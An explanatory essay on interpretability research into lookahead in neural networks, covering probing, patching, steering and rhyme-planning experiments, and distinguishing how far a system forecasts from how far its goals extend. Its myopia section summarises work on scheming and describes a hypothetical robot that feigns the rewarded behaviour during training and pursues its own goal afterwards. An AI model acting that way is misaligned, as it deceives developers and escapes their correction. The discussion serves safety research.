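# Lookahead inside neural networks and what it shows about how far their goals extend

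## What researchers look for inside a network, and the tools they use

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a text or a chess position, into an output, such as the next word or a move. Training sets those numbers, and nobody specifies the steps from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out those steps after training, by recording and altering what happens inside the network. One thing researchers have found is lookahead, in which a network computes with a representation of a later state, move or word before it occurs.

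*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example of lookahead. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal activity representing "rabbit" was already present at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. The network therefore represented a word a whole line ahead, but the result doesn't show whether anything beyond that line affected what it wrote. The same activity could occur in a model that gave no weight to anything after the couplet or in one that chose every word to serve a goal a year away.

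A system's prediction horizon is how far ahead it represents what will happen. Its goal horizon is how far into the future an outcome can be before its value stops affecting what the system chooses. For example, a printed tide table that covers a year has a prediction horizon of a year, but it has no goal horizon because it doesn't choose anything.

### Tokens, layers and two kinds of training

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The model outputs one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token position, and each layer changes them in two ways. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes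 each position separately.

Both components add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has made its addition but the MLP has not. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) Because everything is a sum, an experimenter can add or remove one quantity at one layer and one position and let the rest of the computation run on. And because attention carries information forward, whatever the network computes at a line break remains available at every later position in the next line.

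Most of a language model's training is next-token prediction. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in existing text, then adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. This objective doesn't single out the end of a line. Lookahead can still help, because activations at one position feed into predictions at later positions, and training adjusts the earlier activations to reduce the later errors too.

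In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, perhaps many steps later, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. Many set-ups include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. Some game-playing networks learn this way from the start. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that chat models are first pretrained purely to predict the next token, and that post-training, which commonly includes reinforcement learning, then turns them into assistants. Late rewards can lead training to favour actions with late effects. Researchers look inside the finished network because the reward does not show what the network represents or which factors affect its choices.

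### Five tools

The tools differ in how much they can establish. A probe gives evidence only that some information is present in the activations. Patching and steering test whether changing the activations changes the output. Researchers use transcoders and attribution graphs to try to identify which concepts influenced the output and through what steps, which requires more assumptions.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to recover one piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether a network encodes tense, they feed it thousands of sentences, record the activations, label each sentence past or present, and fit a classifier. They usually use a linear probe, which multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, because a more elaborate probe may compute the answer itself from loosely related clues. A standard check is to train a second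 probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is little evidence that the network encodes tense.

Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another and measures the change in output. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applies it to rhyming couplets. The model reads a first line ending in "fright", so the second line should end in a word like "night". The researchers then replace the activations at one position with those the model computed at the same position for a line with a different rhyme, let the model continue, and count how often the second line ends in that other rhyme.

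Patching usually copies activations between a run on an intact prompt and a run on an altered one, and the direction of copying determines what is tested. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying from the intact run into the altered run tests whether the activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them. The results can differ, as in one worked example where restoring a single late neuron brought the behaviour back because its value already contained the contribution of earlier components. The reverse test showed that the behaviour also depended on an earlier attention component and on the input words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other hazards of patching: the copied activations may carry several correlated pieces of information at once, or may put the network into a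 state that no real input would produce.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a network's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. The vector is usually the average activations on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used this method on questions whose answers were nouns, in pairs such as "eye" and "heart", where one noun takes "an" and the other "a". They averaged the activations at the question mark over 13 questions for each noun, took the difference, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. This could change the answer several tokens later, as well as the words leading up to it. Successful steering shows that the vector can influence the output, but not that the network normally produces its answer that way, since the vector may disturb several concepts at once or work through a route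 that ordinary inputs don't use.

Neurons, the network's individual units, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The next tool, the transcoder, addresses this problem. It is an auxiliary network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents one recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

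In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders to study the Qwen-3 family of open models on prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the article depends on a word that has not appeared yet. The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" correctly, and its features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less probable, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it more probable. The features had almost no effect where the right article was "a", perhaps because the models favour "a" anyway.

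An attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered which others as a model produced a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders and traces influence through the resulting model, which is easier to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test the graph, they replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento".

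That test was necessary because the graph describes the replacement model. The method also takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain how they arose. Barez and colleagues note that fully substituting transcoders into an 18-layer model reproduced the original's top prediction on only about half of the prompts. Error corrections close that gap for any single prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An attribution graph is best read as a detailed hypothesis, and interventions on the original network provide most of the evidence.

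### Why readable information may go unused

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on forever. A probe on its activations at the 6 could probably predict the number ten places later, 26, because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model needs only the last number and a rule for adding two, so nothing inside it has to represent 26. The probe does the extrapolating, so a high score at a distance of ten, or a hundred, would not be evidence of planning.

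Networks also carry information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

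Those were small models of an older type, but the gap persists in current ones and affects lookahead directly. In the largest models Ma and Rui tested from three families, a probe at the line break could detect the coming rhyme. When they patched the activations there, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes to any great extent. The others kept drawing on the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break had almost no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reached a similar result outside poetry. It broke down the activations of a model answering factual questions truthfully or deceptively, intervened on groups of features, and found that many of the features a probe relied on reflected the behaviour but did little to cause it.

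A network can also use a representation for some tasks and not others. Anthropic showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced an internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Researchers who claim that a network "uses" a representation therefore need to specify the behaviour it is used for.

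Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network doesn't use the information a probe has found. If they delete the direction the probe identified and behaviour doesn't change, the network may still hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another path, so a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that claims of planning need causal evidence, and they set two conditions for planning. Forward planning occurs when an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later. The representation must be of the later word itself. In the counting model, changing the 6 would alter every number after it, but the 6 does not represent 26.

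Backward planning occurs when a model's representation of a later word also shapes the steps in between so that they lead to that word. Suppose a model completing "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing this representation stops it from printing "Austin" later. This is forward planning, but there is no reason to suppose that "Austin" helped to produce the "is" in between, which would follow whatever the capital was. In "an accountant", the later word affects the choice of "an", which is backward planning over the shortest possible distance.

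Researchers define planning differently. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes properties of a later token, and they require a causal effect only for planning they call "successful". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires all planning to affect the intermediate steps, so subtracting the feature for the later token must change at least one of the tokens before it. By that definition, the Austin case is not planning. Some of the disagreement over how much language models plan comes from this difference in definitions, so the causal definition, with forward and backward planning kept separate, is safer for comparing studies.

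Backward planning is closer to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal, because something later determines the steps towards it. But the goal horizon depends on whether an outcome counts as good or bad for the system, and the definition covers only which word the system produces.

### Tokens, moves and calendar time

A horizon must also be measured in some unit. Researchers who study language models mostly count tokens, and those who study game-playing networks count moves. Neither count can be converted into hours or years without more information, because one chess move may take a second in a fast game or several days in a game played by post.

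Even within text, the measured lookahead distance depends on the unit. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured lookahead in story events, such as a change in a character's mind or in a relationship. In 2,000 stories by four models, probes could predict an event's type at least four events ahead more accurately than its overall frequency would allow. The average gap between events ranged from 220 characters in one model's stories to 661 in another's, so four events is a different distance in tokens for each model.

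Calendar time is the most important scale for judging how far a model's goals extend, but it is also the scale that token counts track worst. A model can write that a loan is due in 2055 while looking three tokens ahead, and an agent can work through a hundred thousand tokens on a job that ends the same afternoon.

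## Why foresight and goals can come apart

A simple model of choice shows how the two horizons differ. Suppose a system scores an option by predicting the states it would lead to, judging how good each state is, and adding up the results:

V = Σ w(t) · u(s_t), summed over all times t

Here s_t is the state the system predicts for time t, u(s_t) is the value of that state, and w(t) is the weight the system gives to what happens at t. The prediction horizon depends on how far ahead the forecasts reach, and the goal horizon depends on how soon w(t) falls close to zero. The formula allows these two horizons to differ.

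The weights can take several shapes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single-payoff version, in which an option's value is its reward times a weight that depends on the delay. According to the paper, researchers usually model human choices with a hyperbolic weight, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Reinforcement learning normally uses w(t) = γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. A weight could also stay at 1 until a deadline and then drop to zero.

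### Two agents with the same forecast

Two agents can both forecast the next ten steps perfectly and still choose differently. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 at step 1, and option B gives a reward of 3 at step 10. An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.5 values A at 0.5 and B at 3 × 0.5^10, or about 0.003, so it picks A. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values A at 0.99 and B at 3 × 0.99^10, or about 2.71, so it picks B. The options tie when γ = 3γ^10, which happens at a γ of about 0.885.

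If both agents compute their forecasts in the same way and apply the discount afterwards, a probe for the state at step 10 will give the same result in both. A better probe wouldn't distinguish them, because they differ in how they use the forecast. An experimenter could distinguish them by replacing the predicted state at step 10 with a worthless one. The second agent would then switch to A, and the first would not change its choice.

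Even the impatient agent gives step 10 some weight. It would choose B if B's reward were more than 512, because a reward of 512 at step 10 has a discounted value of 512 × 0.5^10 = 0.5, the same as A. With this kind of discounting, a goal horizon is only well defined for outcomes of a given size. If an experiment finds that a small reward a year away has no effect, a very large one might still have an effect.

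The discount factor, γ, also needs a unit of time. A factor of 0.99 per day leaves less than 3% of a reward's weight after a year, while 0.99 per year leaves 99%. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, never-ending stream of reward by over 10%. Estimating a system's γ from its choices will therefore require fairly precise measurements, at least when γ is close to 1.

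### Choosing a distant reward without looking ahead

An agent can also choose option B without representing step 10. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish model-based methods, which use an internal model of the environment to work out what to do, from model-free methods, which learn from experience how good each action is and store the answer. A standard model-free method, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every action it moves that number towards

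R(s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state the agent has just reached, R(s′) is the reward there, and the maximum is over the actions now available.

Suppose option B is a corridor ten steps long with a reward of 3 at the end, γ is 0.99, all the stored numbers start at zero, and each update replaces the old number completely. On the agent's first trip, only the last action gets a new value, 3. On the second trip, the action before it gets 0.99 × 3, or 2.97. The value moves back one step per trip and reaches the entrance on the tenth, by which time it is 3 × 0.99^9, or about 2.74. From then on, the agent picks B by comparing that number with option A's stored value of 1. (This example doesn't discount the first step, so the numbers differ slightly from those above, but the options rank the same.)

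The agent first had to try the corridor ten times, perhaps by exploring at random. But when it chooses, nothing inside it represents the end of the corridor. The 2.74 could equally have come from a reward of 2.74 one step away. A probe for the state at step 10 would either fail or have to compute the answer itself from the agent's current position, as in the earlier example of the model that counts in twos.

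It is debatable whether this agent has a goal horizon of ten steps. It picks B because of the reward at step 10, but that reward influenced it through past experience. If someone removed the reward overnight, the agent would still walk into the corridor the next morning.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated a test of this kind, based on old experiments with rats in mazes. The simulated agent first explored a maze at random. It was then repeatedly placed at one location, where it learned there was a reward, but it never walked there from anywhere else. An agent that relied on stored values learned nothing about the route from this, even when the researchers let it look one step ahead. A model-based agent can work out the route at once. The test therefore distinguishes an agent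 that works out future outcomes from one that has only learned which actions turned out well, even if the two behaved identically beforehand.

So lookahead is neither sufficient nor necessary for distant rewards to shape behaviour. The impatient agent forecasts ten steps ahead but gives little weight to the reward at the tenth. The Q-learner doesn't forecast at all, yet the reward at the tenth step shaped its behaviour during training.

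### The successor representation, where one number sets both horizons

In some systems, foresight and goals extend equally far. The best-known case is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. This representation describes each state by the states that tend to follow it, so two places in a maze count as similar if they lead to the same places. An agent that has learned something about one place can then apply it to the other.

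The construction starts from a table P of one-step probabilities, whose entry for s and s′ is the chance that an agent in state s will be in s′ one step later, given how it usually behaves. Multiplying P by itself gives the chances two steps ahead, P³ gives them three steps ahead, and so on. The successor representation adds these tables together and shrinks each one by a further factor of γ:

M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = (I − γP)^-1

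I is the identity matrix, which stands for being in the current state now. The compact form on the right holds because multiplying the series by (I − γP) cancels every term except I. Each entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect if it starts from s, with later visits counting for less. If r lists the reward in each state, the value of every state is

V = M r

The agent multiplies each state's expected visits by its reward and adds up the results. M already includes the time weights, so γ determines both how strongly the agent represents a distant state and how much it values a reward there.

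In this form, the forecasts of the two agents from before also differ. In a corridor where the agent visits each state once, the entry for the state at step 10 is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, for the first agent and 0.99^10, or about 0.90, for the second, so the second agent represents step 10 more than 900 times as strongly. Multiplying these entries by 3 gives the same values for B as before. An experimenter would need to measure the signal's strength, because a probe can amplify a faint signal and show only that it is present.

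Dayan's original matrix was (I − Q)^-1, where Q plays the role of P. It had no discount factor, but the sum stayed finite because the tasks always ended in some final state. Later work added γ, which extended the matrix to tasks that never end.

An agent can learn M without simulating anything. After each move from s to s′, it shifts the row for s towards one visit to s plus γ times the row for s′. This is almost the same rule as for stored values, with visits in place of rewards, and the result falls between the two kinds of learning described above. In Russek and colleagues' simulations, an agent that learned M this way passed the test with the new reward, because it only had to change r. It failed the test with a blocked passage, because being placed next to the barrier corrected the row for that location but not the rows for places further back. It therefore headed for the barrier instead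 of taking the detour.

M also depends on how the agent behaves. Carvalho and colleagues calculate it for an agent in a small maze. When the agent wanders at random, one fairly distant state has an entry of 0.16. When the agent takes the shortest route to its goal, which passes through that state, the entry rises to 0.66, and the entries for states off the route fall to zero. Here the forecast contains some evidence about the goal, because the expected visits lie on the route to it.

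If an agent chooses by computing M r, rewards beyond the range of M cannot affect its choice, so M limits its goal horizon. But M doesn't contain the rewards. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) takes advantage of this by letting an agent keep M and quickly compute new values when its goal changes. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) shows that the same matrix can predict the discounted total of any signal, such as a sensor reading. A system that only makes forecasts could therefore have a long-range M.

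*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) cites many behavioural and neural results suggesting that people and animals use this mechanism, called a successor representation, though how they learn it is still unsettled. In an artificial network, a researcher would have to show that the forecasts include the discount and that choices depend on them in this way.

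### The argument from limited capacity

A more general argument for a link between foresight and goals is that forecasting uses some of a network's limited weights and limited computation per step. If training favours whatever improves performance, it should tend to shift capacity away from predicting things that never affect the network's choices. A network that represents the state ten steps ahead would then probably do so because that state matters to what it does. The premise that capacity goes to what is useful is common in the field. For example, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a model as something that captures selected properties relevant to its purpose and can leave out the rest.

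Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result. Their agent receives a goal made of sub-goals that it must achieve in order, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. They show that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices across enough goals can recover the probability P of each transition in its environment, with an error of at most

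√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition happens half the time and the agent never falls short, the estimate of the transition's probability can be off by at most 0.5 at depth 3, 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. In the proof, the agent chooses between two ways to meet an either-or goal. Each choice shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices narrow down the probability. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the error fell at about the predicted rate as agents mastered deeper goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate.

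Richens and colleagues also proved a result for short-sighted agents. If an agent only ever has to reach its goal with its very next action, it can behave optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. So agents with short goals can do without a world model, and agents that are competent at a wide range of deep goals can't. (The corridor agent is no exception, because it has mastered only one goal.)

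This link is real, but it runs from goals to foresight. It implies that a system with a poor model of its environment can't reliably achieve long sequences of goals there, not that a system with a good model has distant goals. The theorem for short-sighted agents shows only that they can manage without such a model. Richens and colleagues add that their proof establishes that the model exists, but not what the agent uses it for. Under suitable conditions, they point out, any two of an environment, a goal and a policy can determine the third, but a model of the environment provides only one of them. A goal's depth doesn't measure time either, because a single sub-goal can take any number of steps.

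Finding lookahead in a system can still make it more likely that the system has distant goals, depending on how often systems without such goals have the same lookahead. Suppose that 90% of systems with distant goals had a particular kind of lookahead and only 10% of other systems did. Finding it in a system would multiply the odds that the system has distant goals by nine. If 80% of the other systems had it, the odds would barely change.

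Language models are probably closer to the second case, because they are trained to make forecasts. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, go further and train models to predict a summary of the text to come, so a representation of later text in such a model is a direct result of its training objective. But *Next-ToBE* (2026) finds that even models trained to predict one token at a time anticipate tokens well beyond the next one, and that the models that do this better also tend to write better.

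The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) describes an informal test of whether this lookahead improves prediction. Its author and colleagues trained four ordinary transformers and four in which training could not adjust the activations at one position to help predictions at later ones. The restriction hurt prediction little in the smallest models, with 117 million parameters, and more as they grew to 1.5 billion. They published no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that larger models look ahead because it reduces their prediction error. The capacity argument then explains the lookahead without assuming distant goals.

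The argument works better for a network trained by reinforcement learning to win long games, where a forecast is useful only if it leads to better moves, but it still has two gaps. First, a network with spare capacity can hold information it has no use for, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense. Second, a forecast of the distant future can serve a short-term goal. For example, a trader who sells everything by the evening has good reason to forecast a company's profits for next year, because other people's expectations of those profits affect today's price.

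### Short-sighted values with long foresight

AI safety researchers have described agents like the trader as myopic. Myopia is appealing partly because an agent whose goals don't extend into the future would seem to have no reason to deceive its developers now for a later gain. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates cognitive myopia, which concerns how far ahead a model looks when making predictions, from value myopia, which concerns how far ahead it looks when judging value. These correspond roughly to a short prediction horizon and a short goal horizon. A model predicting the next move in a chess game may need to look several moves ahead, so next-token training encourages foresight even when only the next prediction counts.

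The essay argues that language-model training isn't fully short-sighted about value either. Because training adjusts earlier activations to help later predictions, a model may give up a little accuracy on one token to gain more on others. But this value is accuracy on a text that already exists. One reply to the essay gives the example of a sequence whose second item is always 0 if the first is 0, and is otherwise hard to predict. Training doesn't encourage a model to choose 0 first to make the second prediction easier, because the second item comes from the data whatever the model chose. The essay calls this consequence-blindness, and notes that it only partly holds when models train on text that models have written. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's actions affect its reward.

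Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, ask whether short-sighted values would prevent far-sighted behaviour. They imagine a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward in the current episode (one run of a task) and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that doesn't care about later episodes should press it. In one variation, the button instead takes 10 from every agent after the thousandth time step, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth, its expected loss is more than 1 and it should not press the button. The agent still cares only about its own reward at the present step, but its beliefs about distant time steps make it act as if it were protecting the future.

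They also point out that an agent could have "do not press the button" as an immediate goal. Any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so we can't tell from behaviour alone how far ahead an agent's goals extend. We can't tell from the training set-up either. Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition and warn that the first may not produce the second.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the episode as the period over which training directly pressures a model to do well, and calls a goal that extends past it a beyond-episode goal. He thinks people move too quickly from the idea that a model's goal is to get reward within the episode to the idea that its goal is to maximise reward over all time. In the formula, w(t) is 0 after the episode ends for the first kind of model but not for the second. He also stresses that reinforcement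 learning doesn't settle what goals, if any, the model ends up with. The discount factor that developers use in training is therefore only a clue to w(t) in the finished system.

Carlsmith illustrates a beyond-episode goal with a hypothetical robot from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Its developers reward it for going to location A, but its goal is to be at location B. Training lasts two episodes, and the robot then runs for three more without changes to its weights. If it goes to B during training, the developers' updates will change its goal, so a robot that cares about all five episodes goes to A twice and then to B three times. A robot that cares only about being at B in the current episode goes there straight away, even if it also knows that going to B will lead to an update and that training will end after two episodes, because neither fact gives it a reason to wait.

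## Planned rhymes in language models

The last word of a rhyming line has to fit both the rhyme and the sense. A language model could improvise, writing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing the last word early and writing a line that leads to it. Rhyme is convenient for studying planning because researchers know roughly where the planned word will appear and how it will sound, yet the words just before it don't determine which word it will be.

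### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the carrot

Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They built an attribution graph by working back from "rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme with features for the meaning at the end of the line.

Important parts of the graph were at the line break, with six words still to come before "rabbit". Features at the end of "grab it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then strengthened features at the end of the second line that made the model output the word.

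Interventions on the original model supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. Both "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it", so the model seems to have represented particular words at the line break, not just the sound of the rhyme.

At each token in turn, the researchers also tried suppressing both candidate words and adding a feature for "green" from another poem. This worked only at the line break, the only place where the candidate features were active. The test used features for particular words, so it doesn't show whether changing the rhyming sound at "grab it" would also have worked. The graph suggests that it would, because the sound features there feed into the candidate features.

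A second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line, provided the evidence of backward planning, in which the planned word also shapes the words before it. The "rabbit" features at the line break increased the activity of features for comparisons, which normally become active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to wording that suited "habit", which can describe hunger without a comparison.

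To test how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" while the model completed a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and often changed the whole line to do so. After a first line ending in "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was. One of the published successes ends in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

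Neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", so once a word is active at the line break, the model can write towards it even when that word makes the poem worse. Whatever favours rhyming words must act mostly earlier, when the candidates become active. The experiment therefore shows much more about how the model reaches a chosen word than about why it chose that word.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that their transcoder, despite its 30 million features, may have lacked features for many of the planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it shows that the model can use a planned word that someone else supplies. The model could be choosing planned words itself in anywhere from about half of the poems to all of them.

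### Steering 23 open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. Maar and colleagues instead studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They also used simple steering vectors in place of the transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train.

The researchers collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light". They used 85 of these lines to compute vectors that steer a model from one family to another, such as from "sick" to "pain", and kept 20 for testing. They added the vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and chose the layer and position that worked best. Each model then wrote 50 continuations of each test line.

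The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which have had no post-training and rhymed poorly anyway.

This shows that the end of the first line influences the end of the second. To test whether the words in between had also changed, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had chosen these words to lead up to "trick", it should tend to supply "trick" or a word that rhymes with it, even without the first line.

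All the models did this more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

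The comparison with steering is important because the result for ordinary lines has a duller explanation. A line about a bird's wing tends to lead to another line about birds, and "sing" is a likely ending for such a line whether or not anyone planned it. Steering changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same, so a shared topic explains much less. (It may explain something, since a vector averaged over 85 lines can carry their typical subjects along with their rhyme.)

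Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters upwards. Their test is good evidence that the rhyme affects some of the words before it, but it reveals little about how early this effect starts, because it removes only the final word. A model could still pass if the rhyme first affected its output at the word "golden".

Their closer look at Gemma 2 9B suggests that the influence comes late. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and draw on different earlier tokens. In four couplets, the researchers replaced the activations of just two heads with the values they had under steering. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the old and new continuations. The two heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they made a significant difference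 only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line.

### Memory or a plan?

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Because the last word is the cue for the rhyme, steering there may have altered only the model's representation of the first line, and not a plan for the next. A model that selects its rhyme only at the end of the next line still uses the activations at "wing" to do so. If an experimenter has made those activations resemble those of a word like "night", the model will produce something like "light" without having planned it.

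Ma and Rui ran their patching test on each of the two positions separately, using five pairs of first lines and 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters. For some of these models, the table shows the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme after patching every layer at a given position. Each percentage comes from 100 samples.

| Model | Patched at last word of first line | Patched at line break |
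|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the last word at every layer is almost the same as changing that word in the prompt, because the word affects later tokens only through its activations. High figures for this patch show that a model can rhyme and that it uses the first line to do so. Only the figures for the line break test whether the model has copied information about the rhyme to another position before it starts writing, and of these only Gemma-3-27B's is high.

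Patching one layer at a time showed that the transfer from the last word to the line break in Gemma-3-27B happens around layer 30 of 62. Patching at the last word worked well in the early layers and lost its effect around layer 30. Patching at the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of second lines switched rhyme. This figure is uncertain because the test used only five pairs of lines. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

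Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. In three of them, the line break attends almost exclusively to the last word of the first line. Patching only the route through these five heads switched the rhyme 57% of the time, about nine-tenths of the peak rate, while patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. A larger experiment supported this finding in Gemma-3-27B, where steering at the line break succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40. The same steering had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

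Even in Gemma 3 27B, the line break might hold only a copy of the cue. Changing one rhyme family to another can't show whether the model has stored a sound or a particular word. A better test is to steer between two words that rhyme, which Maar and colleagues did with "light" and "night" after a first line ending in "tight". Steering at the line break changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The line break in the larger model therefore seems to carry some information about the particular word, as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the test used only one prompt, with vectors computed from a handful of couplets.

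Gemma 3 27B apparently has two sources for the rhyme, the line break and the last word, and can use either. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to just one of them, the model still rhymed and planned well. Performance collapsed when they blocked both.

Two studies of very small models found no plan at the line break. One of them, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), used open transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem that stopped before its final word, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when it was injected at the last token of the prompt, but stayed near 5 in 100 million when it was injected at any other token.

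The April version of the paper presented this as a replication of the result on Claude. But the model produces the rhyme from the last token, so the experiment changed the choice as the model was making it, which would also be possible if the model were improvising. A July 2026 correction states that the position is different and that the same intervention has no effect at the line break.

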